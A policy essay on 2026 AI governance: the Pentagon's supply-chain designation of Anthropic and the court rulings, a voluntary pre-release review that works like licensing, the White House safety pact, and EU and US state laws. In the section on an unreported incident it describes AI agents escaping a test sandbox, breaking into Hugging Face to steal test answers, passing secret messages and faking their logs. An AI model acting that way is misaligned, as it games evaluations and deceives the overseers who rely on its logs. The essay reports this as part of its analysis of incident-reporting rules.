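The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He added that Anthropic had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

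Anthropic replied that it could not access a model after the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change, and replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its suppliers test before use. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. By the summer, its lawyers had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model during training.

This concern is more serious, because testers might miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same is true of any company's models. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that only the Pentagon's lack of trust set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, and that this distrust came from the company's questions and public criticism.

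Judge Lin also held that the Pentagon had misused section 3252. According to the legal website Lawfare, Congress enacted it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. The section covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. Judge Lin read this to mean secret attacks, not a company's open refusal of a contract term.

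The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress only asserted that none were available. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the department used Michael's memorandum instead.

Judge Lin's due process ruling followed the pattern of *Mathews* and *Ralls*. The label harmed Anthropic's reputation, and the measures took away its right to compete for federal work. A chance to respond would have been valuable because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how its technology worked. The government showed no emergency. It had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very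 close" to a deal.

### Free speech and punishment

The government may choose its suppliers, but under the First Amendment it may not punish a company for criticising it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

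The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract. They said Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused its terms. Hegseth's threat gives this argument some support, since he made it on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to drop it if Anthropic signed.

Judge Lin thought that other evidence outweighed this. Newspapers had already reported the disagreement when Hegseth made his threat, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any supply-chain concern before then. The official documents also contained direct complaints about Anthropic's speech. Hegseth condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company used the negotiations for public relations. The breadth of the measures also mattered, because a ban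 on all business with defence contractors goes far beyond what the Pentagon would need to change suppliers.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh a worker's or contractor's speech against the government's need to run its operations. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply, since the government had used its power to regulate as well as its power to buy. She also held that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway.

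Anthropic would find it harder to prove retaliation in a case about the June export order. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order that had a legitimate security purpose and contained no retaliatory language. Hostile remarks in separate talking points were not enough. Lutnick's letter likewise gave a security reason and, as far as is known, did not mention Anthropic's opinions. A judge would have to infer his motive from the Pentagon dispute and from how his department treated rival models. In general, retaliation is harder to prove when officials say less about their reasons.

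### The case for deference

The D.C. Circuit gave the government's judgement much more weight. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges also found "novel and difficult questions" in the case and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

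On 25 September, a panel of three federal judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found no breach of the statute or the Constitution, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job.

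The different statutes explain part of the disagreement with Judge Lin. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design, so the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. A company might train its model to refuse certain missions because it honestly believes the model should refuse them. That would not be sabotage in the ordinary sense, but a commander who needed the model would have the same problem as if it had been sabotaged.

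Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from the supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid other contractors from using the supplier, and it does not support a ban at civilian agencies.

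Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but lets the secretary act first if national security urgently requires it. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) explains that the court upheld Anthropic's immediate exclusion on this basis. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its decision on reconsideration around the start of June, about three months after the exclusion began. If urgency can justify skipping notice even while the Pentagon keeps using the product, *Ralls* may give developers little protection when they most need it.

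On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

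As December approached, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider measures, including the ban at civilian agencies.

### What a court can repair

A court can cancel an unlawful order, forbid officials from repeating it and make them disclose their reasons. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the Pentagon's designation only because it sued. Litigation also forced the government to abandon some of its claims, including that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation.

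Courts cannot restore the time a developer loses while an order is in force. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court. If Anthropic had challenged the June order the day it arrived and a judge had suspended it equally fast, the models would have returned only one day before the department lifted the controls. Judge Lin's final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200.

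The cost of waiting depends on how quickly a model becomes obsolete. Suppose competition reduces what a new model can earn by 4 per cent every week, whether or not it is on sale. A developer that cannot sell the model for the first 17 days loses about 9 per cent of the model's lifetime revenue. The loss rises to 63 per cent after 171 days and 69 per cent after 200. These figures are invented, but they show why an early suspension of the order may be worth more to a developer than a complete victory later.

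The developer would probably have to bear that loss. The APA does not allow claims for money damages against the government, and the laws that do rarely cover mistaken regulation. To suspend an order before a final ruling, a judge must also find that the developer is likely to win and that a suspension is in the public interest. The D.C. Circuit's April ruling shows how difficult it can be to get a suspension when the government invokes a war.

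A developer that wins on procedure may still face the restriction. When the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied Hesai a fair chance to respond, it sent the matter back without cancelling the listing. Officials can then correct their procedure and reach the same decision.

Courts are also poorly placed to deal with pressure the government applies without issuing an order. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly denying new contracts to companies that kept doing business with Anthropic. Those companies might never learn why they lost the work, and would struggle to prove the reason to a judge.

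## How voluntary pre-release review came to work like licensing

Government pressure is even harder to prove when a company has formally volunteered. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invited developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release, but left them free to decline. By the end of June, OpenAI had delayed the public launch of a new model at the government's request. Officials finished a framework for these reviews around 1 August but refused to publish it.

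### The steps in the order

The White House abandoned an earlier draft on 21 May and issued the final order twelve days later, giving officials 60 days to design the review. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model would go through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials assess the model with a classified benchmark of hacking ability and may designate it a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | None |
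| The government gets access to a covered model | The developer, which may decline | 30 days at most |
| Trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access | The developer and the government together | None |
| The public gets access | The developer | None |

The review has a sensible purpose. If power companies and hospitals get a few weeks' early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, they can fix some of the flaws in their own software before attackers can use the model.

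The review is also narrow on paper, because officials designate a model only for its hacking ability. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The developer of a specialised medical model can reasonably expect the government not to review the model.

A developer whose model is good at hacking has much less information to work with. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Officials only have to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

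The order also leaves the date of the public launch open. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports a 30-day window, but those 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners have it before the public does. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, the NSA takes a week to designate it, and the government uses its full 30 days. Trusted partners would get the model on about 7 April, and the public launch could follow the next day or in July.

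The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise is narrower than it seems, because it limits what officials may create under that section, while another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models ten days later, it used export-control law and did not need the order. The two documents are legally compatible, although critics called them contradictory and the restriction made the promise less reassuring.

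Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could complain or withdraw from the review, but it could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit. That limit is the most useful part of the order for planning a launch, but it holds only if officials choose to respect it.

### Why refusing is risky

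Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The pressure on AI developers is unusually strong because the government that requests the review also buys AI models and controls exports.

A developer deciding whether to cooperate might compare two costs. Cooperation is the cheaper choice if

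c < r × L,

where c is the cost of cooperating, L is the loss from an official sanction, and r is the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that sanction. As an invented example, suppose a short delay costs 20 million dollars and an export order would cost 400 million. The developer should cooperate if refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 5 percentage points. If the sanction would also cost it 600 million dollars in federal contracts, 2 percentage points would be enough. Officials don't have to threaten anybody, because the developer only has to think that a sanction has become slightly more likely.

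Officials may also restrict a model in good faith rather than in retaliation, because they have not examined it and fear the worst.

Secret criteria increase r. If the hacking test were published, a developer could run it, announce that its model had passed, and refuse the review with some confidence. Officials who restricted the model anyway would have to explain why. When the test is classified, the developer cannot show that its refusal was reasonable, and outsiders cannot tell whether a later sanction is justified.

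The largest developers have some bargaining power, since the government depends on their models. Even after declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. But the same dispute showed that dependence on a company does not stop officials from punishing it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced this choice before the framework existed. On 26 June it announced it had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

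All three statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning think tank. Conner argues that OpenAI had noticed what the government did to Anthropic, whose models were under export controls at the time. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI may also have thought that the request was reasonable, or that good relations with an important customer were worth a short delay. Altman's remark shows only that the company would have preferred not to wait.

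The delay lasted at least 12 days. If competition reduced what the model could earn by 4 per cent a week, as in the earlier example about court delays, the delay would have cost OpenAI about 7 per cent of the model's lifetime revenue, less whatever the trusted partners paid. It also affected competition, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. For a week, Anthropic's customers had a model that officials had approved while most of OpenAI's customers were still waiting for theirs.

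It is unclear what test GPT-5.6 had to pass. The deadline for the classified benchmark was five weeks away when OpenAI agreed to wait, so officials must have used either an unfinished benchmark or their own judgement. An official had mentioned the level of Mythos to Axios as the bar, but that is not a test a developer can run.

A developer planning its next launch could learn from this episode to talk to officials early and expect a limited release first, but it could not learn what would make officials say yes or how long they would take.

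### The unpublished framework

The framework should have answered some of these questions. An official said the framework had met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the framework, while officials largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. A new company might therefore spend a year building a model without knowing about a requirement its biggest competitors had already planned for.

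Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often opposes the administration in court, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions. The group sued on 1 September. In its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that the executive is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release products and which customers can have them.

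The government first produced 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, which Marcus (2026) published in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Then on 30 October it declined to release any part of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list reveals a little about how the review works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

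- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before release, dated 25 June to 17 September;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May.

The earliest of the emails and letters is from the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving individual customers before they had finished writing down how the process should work. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So it seems that a developer submits a list of customers and officials decide which of them may get access first.

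Protect Democracy asked for records showing the framework's legal authority, and the government cited the draft order in response. This suggests that officials had no separate document identifying a statute. The lack of legal authority matters only if companies cannot really refuse, since the government hardly needs a statute to make a request that companies are free to decline.

Officials have reasonable grounds to keep some of this secret. The names of trusted partners would give competitors a customer list and hackers a list of targets. Developers could also game a benchmark whose tasks they had seen. But the steps, the deadlines and the way to challenge a decision seem much less sensitive, and the White House had already outlined the process in the order. The government says it cannot release even part of the seven pages without risking "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny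 found no court ruling on that claim in the documents it reviewed.

In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Foreign governments were also unsure whether developers could share covered models with them.

### Whether this is licensing

Under de facto licensing, companies need official approval to release a model even though no law requires it. Conner argues that several of the administration's steps together amount to such a system, though none does alone. In his view, the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access to them and when companies can release them to the public.

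The evidence is strongest on early access, because government records show officials clearing customers by name. It is also fairly good on timing. OpenAI waited for approval, and the Commerce Secretary publicly announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "approve" Fable 5. The evidence is weakest on standards, because nobody outside the process knows whether the classified benchmark has determined the outcome of any case.

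No developer is known to have openly refused review. Anthropic says it notified officials several times before launching Fable 5 and that they did not object. The June order is nonetheless often treated as a penalty for refusing, and the Cato Institute concludes from it that companies that avoid review will probably face retaliation. If Anthropic's account is right, its mistake was to treat silence as permission, and other developers have good reason to wait for explicit approval, as they would under a licensing system.

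Critics from different parts of the political spectrum use similar language. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also calls the review de facto licensing, and prefers licensed private auditors. Cato, which also opposes formal licensing of AI, calls the review a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than open licensing. When the Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve a drug, it has to give technical grounds tied to specific risks, and the manufacturer can appeal, but a developer that agrees to a private request has no decision to appeal.

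Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner says an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out its Democratic counterpart. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but both would be difficult to detect. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

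There is still a serious case for starting with a flexible, voluntary scheme. Officials designed this review in two months, while Congress has debated AI for years without passing a comprehensive statute. Officials can also change the review easily if the benchmark turns out to measure the wrong thing. The Congressional Research Service says early access could help the government find dangerous capabilities sooner and work more closely with developers on security. Even Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

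But the same analysts warn of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and a reckless developer would have the most reason to decline. Informal pressure closes those gaps by making the scheme less voluntary. A danger serious enough to justify such pressure also justifies an open legal duty with published procedures. Few advantages of a flexible start depend on secrecy. Officials could revise a public framework every month, keep the test questions classified, and still tell developers how long a review will take and who decides.

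"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the administration handled the leading models that summer. It is less certain whether the term describes a lasting system, because the evidence comes from only a few releases.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, after a series of security incidents involving AI models, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Unlike the framework, the document was public from the start. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection:

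1. controls on what models can do;
2. internal monitoring of those controls;
3. independent audits;
4. oversight by the company's board.

According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should track a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and help prevent the model from hacking other systems. Staff responsible for oversight should have enough authority to do their jobs. An independent committee of the board should review reports on how well the controls are working.

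The agreement has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

The wording is also weak. The companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and they use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. Connor Martin is a former deputy director of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise. When CFIUS negotiates an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

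Even that promise raises a legal question, since antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Martin thinks companies could read the president's signature as a signal that federal enforcers would not object, but the document does not say so. A company's lawyers would want a more definite assurance before its engineers met with a rival's to agree on how quickly to release models.

Martin's larger objection is economic. A company will move money from capabilities to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety is worth at least as much to it as the next dollar spent on improving the model. A fine or the loss of customers after a bad audit could change that calculation, but a promise without consequences does little to change it.

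Cato viewed the Joint Commitment more favorably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. This is consistent with Cato's criticism of the pre-release review, because the Joint Commitment relies on companies to control themselves and gives no official the power to approve a model.

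### The December deadlines

The administration gave the job of following up to a task force that it calls the Super Intelligence Force. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now appearing in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

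| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

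These dates make oversight somewhat more predictable. The White House published them in advance, they are the same for all six companies, and anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also replace some of the vague language that Martin criticised.

Most of the substance is still undecided. The January standards are internal to each company, so a careless company could meet the deadline with much weaker rules than a cautious one. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own standards may then approve the careless company. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

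It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The pledges are voluntary and carry no stated penalty, but the same was true of the request to delay GPT-5.6. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic while negotiating the company's contract. A company might reasonably worry that officials with power over contracts and exports would hold a broken promise against it. The deadlines may therefore have more force than Martin expects, but a company cannot know in advance how much.

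Meeting the published deadlines also does not exempt a company from pre-release review, shorten the review or limit the government's export powers. A developer could hire its auditor, adopt strict standards and convene its board by the end of January and still not know whether it could release its next model in February.

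## The binding rules in force in the European Union and US states

Developers can be more certain of their obligations under the European Union's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because legislators published the thresholds, deadlines and maximum fines in advance. Only the EU's law lets officials take a model off the market. The state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

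### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for instance, that an inefficient training run produced a model no more capable than many below the threshold. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the strict rules apply.

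The Commission also has some discretion below the 10²⁵ threshold. It can designate a smaller model based on factors such as its test results and number of users, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. A developer well above the threshold therefore knows that the rules cover its model, but one with a very capable model just below it cannot be sure whether the Commission will designate it.

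### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- maintain "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on.

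These duties are standards, because a developer cannot tell from the Act how much security is adequate. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A company that signs its safety chapter must write a framework that sets in advance the level of risk it will accept, and must send the Commission a report on each model. The chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

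The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

Signing is voluntary. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta refused in July 2025. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. It gains freedom over its methods but loses some predictability.

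### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

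A case that ends in a recall could go through these steps:

1. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, asks the developer for documents or information. It must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
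3. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. The Commission tells the developer what it intends to do and normally allows at least ten working days for a reply.
5. The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and states its exact grounds.
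6. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it, after sending its preliminary findings and hearing the developer's response.

The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks fail. These talks are quicker and less hostile than litigation, but they are private, so one developer cannot easily learn from another's case what the Commission considers adequate.

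The EU AI Office may be too small to supervise general-purpose models well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. An understaffed office may enforce even clear rules unevenly, because it has to choose which companies to examine.

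Before August, the Commission had to use other laws against generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Three state laws built on one model

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, set the pattern for the other states. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under California's law.

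Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must then follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

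Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

New York and Illinois copied most of this, including both thresholds. The main differences appear in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

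| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement filed with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

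In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The filing requirement in New York and Illinois is a little like licensing, in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law gives officials a test for rejecting a model. The penalty for not filing, imposed after notice and a hearing, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

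### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. AI agents built on the two models found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Many people had expected the state laws to bring this kind of event to light.

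OpenAI revealed its role voluntarily, but it may have had no duty to do so. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth has three conditions:

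- the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception;
- it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. A California official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for the law to apply, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

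Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the deception much clearer than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but do not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

California's 15-day deadline is therefore a precise rule that depends on a vague standard, since a developer may not know whether it has had an incident it must report. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often need the report itself to tell whether an incident meets the conditions for reporting. They would let an agency refine the definition through published regulations, and would require reports on more kinds of incident, including some that have not yet harmed anyone. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this broader reporting, because its five-day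 deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is injured.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This test would be much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", but it closely describes the last accident and could miss a different one.

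### When a company writes its own rules

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses what goes into its safety framework and is then legally bound to follow it. Developers should find the law easiest to predict when they write the requirements themselves, yet OpenAI is in a dispute over what its own framework requires.

In the framework it published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, which match the four main risks in the EU's Code. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says that OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It alleges at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published risk assessments under its older Preparedness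 Framework, but the Midas Project objects that these do not assess loss of control.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that it assessed the models but did not publish the results in the form its framework describes. That may not be enough, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be 3 million dollars, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Other developers might still respond to the case by promising less, since they would be less likely to violate a vague framework.

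The state has few ways to discover such breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

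Illinois will check on large developers more systematically from 2028. Each one will have to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. By mid-September, neither that investigation nor the Midas Project's complaint had led to a reported penalty, so no court had yet interpreted the law's vaguer terms.

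### Laws that change before they take effect

Published dates help developers only if regulators keep to them. The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models but delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, only nine months before the rules were due to apply. The final amendments moved the main date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Companies that had prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to, which left them worse off than those that had bet on a delay.

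New York changed its law even more. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed them the following March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced a definition based on computing with the 500-million-dollar revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from 10 million and 30 million dollars to 1 million and 3 million. Developers still had nine months to prepare for the final text.

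New York's law could change again, because the state's financial regulator can make further rules and add reporting requirements. In California, by contrast, the technology department must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Few AI laws aim for predictability as explicitly as California's, which also requires the department to consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them.

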